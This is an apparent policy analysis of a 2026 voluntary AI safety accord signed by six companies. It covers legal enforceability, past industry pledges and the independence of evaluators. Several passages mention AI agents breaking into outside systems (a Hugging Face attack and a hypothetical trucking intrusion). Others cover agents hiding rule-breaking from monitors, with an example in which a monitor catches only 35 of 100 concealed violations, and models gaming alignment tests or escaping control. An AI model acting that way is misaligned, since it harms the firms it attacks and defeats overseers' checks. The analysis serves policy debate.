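In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) argues that the president's signature matters because it turns self-regulation, once a bet that the companies made for themselves, into state policy, with no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. He slightly overstates his case when he writes that the document hands audits over to the companies' boards, since the evaluator does the assessing and the board committee receives the result. But his main point is a good one. It is more awkward for officials to tell a company that its efforts fall short when the president has signed the arrangement and called it a constitution than when those efforts are private.

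Events in December count somewhat against this. The administration's Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and obtained dates from them, so the president's endorsement hasn't stopped officials from asking for more. But as Stan points out, the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. For the board committees, each company promises only to "aim" to hold a meeting by the end of January.

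### What a moral promise binds

Newsweek's commentary objected to Trump's phrase "morally binding". According to *Media Monitor*, it argued that AI can't conceive of morality and that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms.

The remark about AI is beside the point, because nobody expects the models to keep the promise. The remark about boardrooms is mostly a jibe, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against it. A more serious argument is that a moral promise binds the person who made it, and executives leave. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had resigned as its chief executive by mid-November, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an issue of a weekly newsletter that many AI safety researchers read. A legal duty would have stayed with Nvidia whoever ran it. Huang's successor might reasonably feel bound by the Accord because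 it carries the company's name, or might see it as a personal promise Huang made at a lunch.

So far the departure doesn't seem to have taken Nvidia out of the Accord, since the company is among the six that agreed to the December deadlines. The real test would come if keeping the promise became expensive and the decision fell to someone who had never made it.

### Safety researchers who would add to it

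The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits and writers who worry mainly about people losing control of very capable AI. Its members disagree about many things, including whether anyone should build such systems.

David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader who said that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law", comes closest to the view that it is useful but too weak. Someone with that view would keep the four layers, because they might have made the warnings inside OpenAI harder to dismiss, and would add what they lack, starting with published results and a legal duty to comply.

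Two weeks after the signing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, neutrally described the Accord in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The same issue covered the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Under the Accord, each company checks its own models, while Team Human wants countries to restrain all of them together.

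The introduction is neutral, but in November the center organized a public statement that called Anthropic, one of the six signatories, unsafe. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, another signatory, on safety.

### Audits while development speeds up

Basu summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." For people whose main fear is the speed of development, pressing ahead undoes much of the benefit of self-policing. An evaluator who finds that a company's monitoring works has no say in whether or how soon the company trains its next model.

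Faster releases also make each audit less useful. If a company releases a new model every six weeks rather than once a year, eight or nine generations pass between yearly audits, and the evaluator's report describes controls that the company built for models it has already replaced. Continuous access, which Amodei has proposed, would help, but the evaluator's staff would still have to understand each new model before the next one arrived.

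Anthropic warned investors in its revised prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quoted the line and called it a highly scary sentence for a company to put in such a document. The warning is more specific than most of the remote risks that lawyers list in prospectuses, because it refers to a definition that Anthropic had already written for its own use. The Accord's list of risks doesn't include this acceleration.

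A list of risks can also miss abilities that nobody anticipated. In early December, federal agencies and a group of large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of cryptography after advances in breaking the old ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, concluded that AI will gain abilities in ways people weren't considering in advance, and that it is a mistake to assume it will do only a fixed list of things. He was writing about AI in general, not about the Accord, whose list is open-ended. Still, evaluators tend to test for risks that somebody has named, so an open-ended list helps only if someone is assigned to look for unnamed ones.

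On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They asked Washington to create international means of deliberately slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. They wanted these means in place before they were needed, not an immediate slowdown. The Accord provides no such means. The petition complicates Trump's case for self-policing, which relies on the companies' expertise, because so many of their experts wanted the government to be able to stop them.

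The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go much further than the Accord. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence, in the word's older sense, for about two decades. In May 2026, four months before the Accord, its *Summary* (2026) set out a draft treaty modeled on nuclear nonproliferation agreements. Member countries would promise not to develop AI capabilities that might lead to superintelligence. The treaty would set thresholds for the size of training runs, and governments would monitor or prohibit runs above them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with compliance verified by tracking AI chips.

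The treaty would therefore act before a dangerous model exists, whereas the Accord's controls start when training starts. MIRI's reasoning implies that no audit could be good enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a company could pass every check on its monitoring and still build a system that escapes its control, because monitoring would record the escape without preventing it.

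*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly illustrates how an accurate warning could reach the right people without changing what they do. Researchers at a leading company find evidence that its newest model is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. In one of the two endings, the committee decides not to slow down, and people lose control of the AI. The scenario is fiction and predates the Accord, so it isn't evidence about what the six companies' directors would do.

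How convincing these arguments are depends on how soon such systems will arrive, which nobody knows. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, wrote in November that AI able to do all remote work, or to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

But the summer's incidents came from ordinary security failures that better checks could have fixed, however fast AI was developing. So even someone who expects superintelligence within a year has reason to want working monitors this winter, and would be wrong to treat the audits as worthless because they aren't a treaty. The audits would be a mistake only if they made a treaty or a law less likely.

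### How a weak pledge could do harm

The day after the signing, Bode (2026) wrote in *Trump's New 'AI Guardrails' Are Worthless Gibberish* that the Accord's goal was to give the impression that the companies could responsibly regulate themselves. He also blamed news organizations for helping to persuade voters that real oversight of companies isn't necessary.

Bode's claim about motives is hard to prove, and the argument doesn't need it. A pact that all six companies signed in good faith could have the same effect. The argument needs three premises:

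1. The summer's incidents had made a binding law more likely than usual.
2. The Accord makes that law less likely, or later, because people come to believe that someone has dealt with the problem.
3. The protection lost in this way is greater than the protection that the Accord provides.

Some evidence supports the idea that the incidents had created a temporary opportunity to pass a law. Worry about AI extended beyond Trump's opponents. The Patriot Post's *Will ‘Self-Policing’ Be Sufficient for ‘Super Intelligence’?* (2026), from a conservative website, described a technology "that has Americans worried". Newsweek also reported an unusually broad consensus in Congress on AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor*. But Newsweek attributed it to competition with China, which could just as easily lead to a law to speed AI up. House Speaker Johnson, who would have to find the votes, had called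 agreement in Congress elusive.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often push for environmental rules. They told participants about voluntary programs by companies and measured how much regulation people then wanted. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

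The Accord fits that description fairly well, although Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it. However, the experiments measured what people wanted, and Congress often doesn't pass what people want. AI may also differ from pollution, because another break-in could quickly undo the reassurance. Campaigners are still active. Team Human launched within two weeks of the lunch, and in November Mowshowitz was telling his readers not to give up on government action.

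It is harder to judge whether the lost protection outweighs the gain. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when a company can prevent a law by improving voluntarily, and found that everybody can end up better off. As a simplified example, suppose that a law would be worth 10 to the public, and that campaigning for it costs 4 and always succeeds. The public campaigns and ends up with 6. Now suppose the companies offer a voluntary pledge worth 7. A law would add only 3, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns and the public keeps the 7, which is 1 more than it would have had by campaigning for the law.

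The result depends on people knowing what the pledge is worth. If it is worth 2 but everyone believes it is worth 7, they still stay at home and end up with 2, when they could have had 6 by campaigning. On this account, a weak pledge does harm mainly when people overrate it, because they would campaign if they knew its true value.

This is the most persuasive form of the critics' case, because without published audit results voters and legislators can't easily tell a pledge worth 7 from one worth 2. Publishing the results would remove much of the danger without a new law.

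### What happened after the 2023 pledges

The voluntary commitments of 2023 are the obvious precedent, and they offer evidence both for and against the view that the Accord is too weak. Seven AI companies made promises to the Biden administration that July, and eight more followed in September. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, raised doubts similar to those raised about the Accord three years later. The companies had promised to test models that they already tested, and the text didn't specify how the models would be tested or by whom.

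But the Biden administration had presented the 2023 commitments as a stopgap while it prepared rules. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described officials as moving "urgently on regulatory action." According to Slaughter and May, the White House also recognized that reducing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The commitments didn't stop the executive branch from acting. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

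Congress passed no general law on frontier AI safety before Biden left office, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Blaming the pledges for the lack of a law would be unfair, since Congress struggles to pass laws on technology whether or not companies have promised anything.

Biden told the public that the promises he obtained from the companies weren't enough, while Trump used the ones he obtained to argue that the companies should police themselves. If people rely on the president to tell them whether a pledge has solved the problem, the Accord is more likely to take the place of a law than Biden's agreement was, even though its text allows for one.

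### Whether anything stronger was on offer

Defenders of the Accord can reply that the critics are comparing it with a law that nobody was going to pass. Axios reported in June, in *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), that the administration had made opposition to AI regulation a cornerstone of its agenda. If the realistic alternative was no agreement, then the Accord's four layers of checks, however vague, were a gain.

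Critics who wanted a treaty that autumn face the strong objection that one was politically unlikely. The Star reported in the week of the signing that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even after progress at his summit with Xi. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't yet exist. A federal statute was only a little more likely, given what Johnson had said about Congress.

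It is less convincing about what the executive branch might have done. Axios also reported in June that the White House intervened with companies case by case, through executive actions and voluntary frameworks, while insisting that AI shouldn't be regulated. By early August, Axios reported, Altman had talked with the White House about building tools the government could use, if it ever needed to, to pace AI development. The administration was evidently willing to use its power over AI companies, and at least one of their chief executives was willing to discuss ways to slow development.

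The reply is weakest as a defense of the text, because the companies could have promised more without Congress. Four of them had promised public reports in 2023 and could have repeated that promise in one sentence. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for laws to protect whistleblowers, and either could have proposed a line on whistleblower protection. The most likely explanation is that six rivals had to sign the same page within days of the first draft, so it ended up close to what the least willing of them would accept. That would excuse the companies that wanted more, but it would also make the Accord a poor guide to how much the others could do.

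Mowshowitz suggested that people should ask whether they would ideally want a pause before asking how to get one. The same advice applies to the Accord. Its defenders tend to confuse the two questions, treating a stronger measure as undesirable because it looked impossible on 29 September. Critics also fear a harm that would come later, when a senator at a hearing asks why the country needs an AI safety law and a company's witness answers that the industry already has an agreement with the president's name on it.

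## Whether anything can hold the companies to their promise

Under the text of the Accord alone, nothing happens to a company that ignores it. Safety advocates pointed out within days that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). But American laws on advertising, share sales, accidents and government contracts still apply to AI companies, and some of them could make a broken promise expensive. Most of these legal options depend less on the Accord's text than on what a company later tells people about it.

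Nobody seems to have tried to enforce the promise yet. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and several states are suing OpenAI, but mostly over conduct before the signing.

### Why the Accord is probably not a contract

A court will normally treat an agreement as a contract only if the parties meant it to bind them legally, each side gave something in exchange, and the terms are clear enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them.

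The evidence on intent is poor for anyone hoping to sue. Trump's phrase implies that the promise isn't legally binding, and House Speaker Johnson stressed that it was voluntary. The word "should" also suggests that it isn't binding, although a lawyer could cite the later sentence committing the companies to the measures as evidence that it is.

The exchange that a contract requires is also hard to find. The accord reads like six parallel declarations, and nothing in it makes Google's duties depend on whether Meta performs its own. A company could still argue that it signed only because its rivals did, since one promise can be given in exchange for another. The government gave nothing in return. Trump signed, but the text doesn't commit him to buying a product, speeding up a permit or shielding anyone from lawsuits.

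Some of the wording is unclear, so a judge would have to decide how good controls must be to count as "robust" and how often counts as "regularly". The promise to work with an outside evaluator is the easiest to judge, because a company either has one or doesn't.

Even if a judge found a contract, it is unclear who could enforce it. A rival would have to show what it lost when another company failed to set up a board committee. A member of the public would have to show that the signatories intended to give her enforceable rights, but the page mentions only earning her confidence. Someone who reasonably relied on a promise and lost money as a result can sometimes win without a contract. A hospital that chose its supplier because of the Accord could try this argument, but it would do much better to write the same promises into its purchase agreement.

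Little legal analysis of the Accord has been published so far. Writers who disagree about its merits agree that it is voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step and describes it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. Wheeler thinks it falls well short, largely because it relies on self-regulation.

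### Promises to customers

Suppose one of the six companies announces on its website that it follows the Accord, but never hires an outside evaluator. Suppose also that in March one of its agents breaks into a trucking firm's dispatch system and stops deliveries for two days.

The website is probably the company's biggest legal problem. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC would have to show that the company made a claim that was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and important enough to affect what customers did. It wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

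The most useful analysis of this route is *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a law firm's note published four days after the first seven companies made their promises to the Biden White House. It argued that the FTC could enforce those promises because a company can deceive people in a blog post or at a public event as easily as in a contract. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programs. In 2014 it settled with 14 companies over the Safe Harbor program, which governed the transfer of Europeans' personal data to the United States. It had also challenged companies that misstated their compliance with the advertising industry's own codes.

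Vague wording is less of a defense in an FTC case than in a contract case. The FTC judges wording by the overall impression it would give an ordinary consumer. According to the note, the agency has won settlements this way over privacy policies that hardly anyone can follow.

Most of this reasoning also applies to the Accord. Its opening sentence is about earning the confidence of customers and the public, so a company would struggle to argue that it wasn't addressing them. It would be harder to show that the promise affected anybody's decisions. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday may never have heard of the Accord, so a bank that asked about it before signing a contract would provide much better evidence.

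Companies also have an incentive to say little about their compliance. A regulator can check the claim "We follow the Accord" because it is a statement of fact, whereas the signed page is mostly a promise about the future. A company that neglects its audits is therefore harder to pursue if it keeps quiet about them than if it publicly claims to comply.

In a first case of this kind, the FTC usually can't fine the company. It obtains an order instead, and fines follow if the company breaks it. Such an order could be the most valuable result available, because it could make the Accord's outside evaluation a legal duty for an AI company. Google accepted a similar order in 2011, after a dispute over an early social network. The order required an outside assessment of Google's privacy program every two years for 20 years. The next year Google paid $22.5 million for breaking the order, partly over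 false claims that it followed an advertising code.

The 2023 note predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the Biden-era promises. The agency seems to have brought no case over them since, even though some companies plainly fell short.

### Whether the FTC would bring such a case

Although the FTC has narrowed its work on AI under Trump, this route remains open. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them.

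In the FTC's best-known retreat, its two commissioners voted in December 2025 to set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, and concluded that the company had broken no law, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies. The original complaint was that customers could use Rytr to write fake reviews, whereas a company that lied about its own audits would be making the false statement itself. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the FTC would ignore a false claim about the Accord, though it does suggest that the agency gives weight to the White House's AI policy.

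The FTC is already investigating two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer. News of it came out the day after the signing, in Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena an agency uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue.

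Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. By the end of the month, it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

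The FTC's investigation began before the Accord, so enforcing the Accord can't have been its original purpose. But the request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, and what they have told customers now includes the Accord. The subpoena doesn't accuse the companies of anything, and many investigations end without an accusation.

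The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which obtained the companies' December deadlines, so he is well placed to learn if a company misses one. But he may be reluctant to act on it, because that would amount to announcing the failure of an agreement the president compared to a constitution.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general can act without waiting for Ferguson. Their consumer protection laws closely resemble the federal one, and many allow fines in a first case. California's law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large for a product with millions of users.

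Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes claims that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states.

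In these accounts, the suit rests on what OpenAI told families about a chatbot, not on the Accord. That is unsurprising, because the four layers contain little about how a chatbot should treat a distressed teenager. Florida couldn't have relied on the Accord either, because it sued OpenAI in June and made a further request to a court on 28 September, the day before the signing.

These cases could still affect the Accord's legal weight. If a court holds that OpenAI's general assurances about safety were specific enough to mislead people, a later claim based on "robust internal controls" becomes easier to bring. If the court treats the assurances as ordinary sales talk, the companies can cite the ruling against such a claim.

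### Promises to investors

Shareholders in the imaginary company would have a separate complaint if the company had told them that an independent evaluator was checking its controls, and the share price fell when the break-in revealed that this was false.

Investors suing under the main federal rule against securities fraud would have to show that the statement was false and mattered to investors, and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They would also have to show that they relied on the statement, which courts often presume for widely traded shares, and that they lost money because the truth came out. If the shares fell because the whole market did, the investors would recover little.

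Courts regularly reject suits over vague self-praise, which they call puffery. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the insurer Cigna that relied on general statements about its commitment to compliance. A suit over a sentence in an annual report about "robust" controls might fail for the same reason.

A specific claim about an audit is much riskier. In January 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and telling investors that its dams had valid stability certificates. Vale settled for about $56 million in 2023. The regulator could bring the case without a law on dam safety because it could compare what Vale had said about the audits with how Vale had obtained them.

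The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did on 19 November. An investor who can trace shares to the offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company knew it was false. Any statements Anthropic made about its safety practices in those documents therefore probably expose it to more legal risk than Amodei's signature on the Accord does.

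### What the victim of a break-in would have to prove

The trucking firm is neither a customer nor a shareholder, so it would have to sue for negligence. It would have to show that the AI company owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its loss.

The Accord could help most in establishing what reasonable care involves. Judges and juries often look at what an industry normally does, although they can demand more. In the classic American case, two tugboats without working radios missed a weather warning and lost their barges in a storm in 1928. Most tugs had no such radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

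The word "should" weakens the Accord as a contract but helps a victim who sues for negligence, because a statement by six leading developers of what every frontier company ought to do comes close to describing reasonable care. The victim might even use it against a developer that never signed. But a defendant can use it too, by showing the jury its review team, evaluator and board committee, even if none of them was effective.

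Causation would be harder to prove, because the company could argue that a yearly audit would have missed the weakness its agent found. Many courts also refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, and two days of missed deliveries may fall into that category.

California's 16 November suit against OpenAI is the closest real case. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is central to negligence, so the case may show how courts judge an AI developer's precautions.

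A lawsuit over the attack is unlikely to show much about the Accord, which the companies signed eleven weeks after the attack began. California's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using precautions that a defendant took after an accident to prove that it was careless before, because otherwise companies would be afraid to fix anything. Lawyers could argue about whether signing the Accord counts as such a precaution. The rule wouldn't stop the victim of a break-in next spring from using the Accord as evidence, because the companies signed it before then.

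### The government as a customer

A federal agency that buys AI services could copy the four layers into its contracts, and a company that ignored them would then be in ordinary breach of contract.

The penalties could be much larger if the company lied to get paid. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss, plus fines, from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The government has to show that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay. An employee who knows about the lie can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a case a former employee brought over its compliance with federal cybersecurity rules.

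This would suit the Accord unusually well, because insiders would know if an audit was missing or useless, and outsiders wouldn't. But it works only if an agency puts the terms into a contract, and no agency is known to have done so.

Officials can also apply cruder pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called this an implicit threat to all future frontier models. Before the Accord existed, it argued that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests.

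That argument weakens the view that the Accord is toothless. A company that remembers June may well hire its auditor on time, whatever the text requires. But this kind of pressure enforces what officials want at the moment, which may differ from what the Accord says. An administration could punish a company that had kept every promise and overlook violations by one it favored. There would also be no hearing at which to argue about what the Accord means.

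### How companies treated their earlier promises

Since the legal routes are uncertain, the companies' past behavior is some of the best evidence of whether they will keep their promise. Every Accord signatory except xAI joined the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House.

Besides the public reports, the eight promises included internal and external testing and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). That October, Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) defined some of the loose terms. It described red-teaming, for example, as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. When Trump revoked the order, the companies were again largely left to interpret their promises for themselves.

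*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' disclosures against specific criteria drawn from the eight promises. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The researchers could score only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons not to reveal their defenses to thieves. A company that scored zero may therefore still have protected its models. The scores measure how far outsiders could confirm that companies had kept their promises, and for about half the criteria they couldn't confirm it.

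The high scores need to be read as carefully as the low ones. A year after OpenAI topped the table, its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company can publish more than its competitors about its safety work and still miss an alert from its own monitoring tool. A similar scorecard in 2027 would be based on even less information, because the Accord requires no public reports.

The Seoul promises of May 2024 were tougher on paper. Sixteen companies made them, including every Accord signatory except Nvidia, and agreed to publish their safety policies by a summit in France in February 2025. Each promised to name the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

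Most of the leading developers published something, so the promise had an effect, but the timing and quality were uneven. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline, missed its own target for finishing it, and published the final version in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and there was no agreed way to settle the dispute.

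In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on.

Kaplan's reason has some merit. If the most cautious company stops and the others don't, less cautious companies will develop the most advanced AI. But the same reason applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the promise was valuable because the company could be expected to keep it even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

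The episode also shows a gap in every legal route described above. Consumer and securities laws can punish a company for pretending to keep a promise, but they generally don't stop it from withdrawing the promise openly, so any of the six companies could probably leave the Accord by announcing it in a blog post.

### The November statement on Anthropic

Even without a court, critics can try to embarrass a company that breaks its promise. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision on pausing.

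*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Such a broad coalition is hard to dismiss as one faction's grudge, though its members may have signed for different reasons. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless could accept the charge of hypocrisy, and so could someone who thinks it exaggerates the danger to win favorable rules. But the statement came from a center whose director has advised a competitor. It singles out Anthropic without establishing that Anthropic is less safe than the other five companies.

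Anthropic answers the complaint about pausing much as Kaplan did in February, by saying that acting alone wouldn't make anyone safer. Its conduct since then has been less consistent with that answer than its critics might expect. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a short time, but nobody else had agreed to wait, so Anthropic was evidently still willing to slow down alone, even though it had given up its obligation to do so.

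Investors don't seem to have minded the statement. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. That is only one day, and shareholders may have expected the company to make money whether or not it was safe. But the rise gives little support to the idea that markets punish a company for abandoning a safety promise.

### What would settle the question

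The 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors could provide the clear test case that the Accord needs. If a company missed it and kept telling customers that it followed the Accord, the FTC or a state could sue without arguing about what "robust" means. A ruling that the claim was deceptive would give the Accord some legal force. If officials knew about the false claim and did nothing, the promise would in practice be only morally binding, as Trump described it.

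Even if all six companies hire auditors on time, the legal question will stay open, because hiring an auditor is cheap. A better test would be what happens when an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch, but outsiders could learn about that only if the company had to report it. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that rules can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right, the Accord's companies could have made promises specific enough for a court to enforce, and could still do so when they write their shared standards in January.

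## Whether evaluators hired by the companies can be independent

An AI company that hires an outside evaluator this winter will choose the evaluator, agree with it on what it may examine and, in most cases, pay it. The Accord's third layer calls for an "independent" evaluator but leaves all of those decisions to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described such arrangements since the signing, and Anthropic's, as described, gives the evaluator considerably more freedom.

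### Choosing, paying and setting the scope

An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to soften a bad finding. But the company's right to choose its evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five honest firms use different methods to judge the same monitoring system, and three of them would fail it. A company that talks to all five before signing can hire one of the other two. Controlling the scope of the evaluation has a similar effect, since even a strict evaluator will write a favorable report if it sees only the parts that work.

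AI evaluators also depend on the company for access to its models. A financial auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but an AI evaluator can get an unreleased model only from its developer. An evaluator that refuses all payment may still hold back criticism for fear of losing that access.

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published an experiment on these audits. They randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

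The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to remeasure than a monitor's ability to catch a deceptive agent. Still, changing the terms of the work improved the reports without anyone having to find more honest auditors. Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law also suggested random assignment, but under the Accord each company picks its own evaluator.

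### What financial auditing did about it

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. If Andersen had challenged the accounts, it would have risked losing both. Congress responded in 2002 by adding restrictions, but it still let companies pay their own auditors. Only some of those restrictions would be easy to copy for AI.

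An audit firm can't own shares in a client, and neither can the staff who work on the audit or their spouses. The same rule can apply to AI evaluators with little difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already includes a similar rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

**Consulting.** Auditors can't keep a client's books or design its financial systems, because they would later be checking their own work. An equivalent rule for AI would bar evaluators from building the monitors they assess. It is harder to decide when advice becomes design. An evaluator who finds a flaw in a monitor usually has a good idea of how to fix it, and so few people understand these systems that the company has strong reason to ask.

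A public board inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing. AI evaluators have no such regulator, only voluntary standards such as the minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

Investors can sue an auditor for approving false accounts used in a share offering. An AI evaluator that wrongly clears a company's controls faces much less legal risk, partly because the Accord doesn't require a published opinion that anyone could rely on. A court would also struggle to decide whether the evaluator had been careless, since the profession hasn't agreed on what careful work looks like. But heavy liability might drive out small nonprofits and lead the remaining evaluators to write reports that avoid firm conclusions.

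Four days before the signing, METR's Ajeya Cotra made a similar point about methods in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thought that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. AI evaluators also lack common rules like the ones accountants use to check a balance sheet, so they have to work out the rules as they go. That leaves more room for judgment, which makes a biased evaluator harder to catch.

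### Two evaluators who both satisfy the Accord

In her Fortune article, Desai argues that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. She wants evaluators to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria and have someone else review the quality of their work. Her own firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would probably gain business from these rules.

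Two assessments could be very far apart. In a made-up example, the software a company uses to monitor its AI agents raises 400 alerts over three months.

The first evaluator spends two weeks on the evaluation. It reads the company's monitoring policy, interviews the manager and picks 40 of the alerts at random. Staff had reviewed all 40 within a day. The evaluator reports that the monitoring works as intended.

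A rival evaluator spends two months on the same system. It stages 200 runs in which an agent deliberately breaks a rule, and in half of them it tells the agent to hide what it is doing. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 open violations but only 35 of the 100 hidden ones. The evaluator reports these results. It also reports that the monitor doesn't cover part of the company's network, because one group of test machines was never connected to it.

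Either firm would fit the Accord's description of an independent evaluator assessing whether the controls work. The firm that sampled alerts didn't lie or cut corners by the standards of ordinary compliance work. But it looked only at existing alerts, so it couldn't have found any that the software failed to raise. A company choosing between the two would know in advance that this firm was cheaper, quicker and much less likely to embarrass it.

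### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The announcement refers to both the Accord and the stronger promise in Amodei's September essay.

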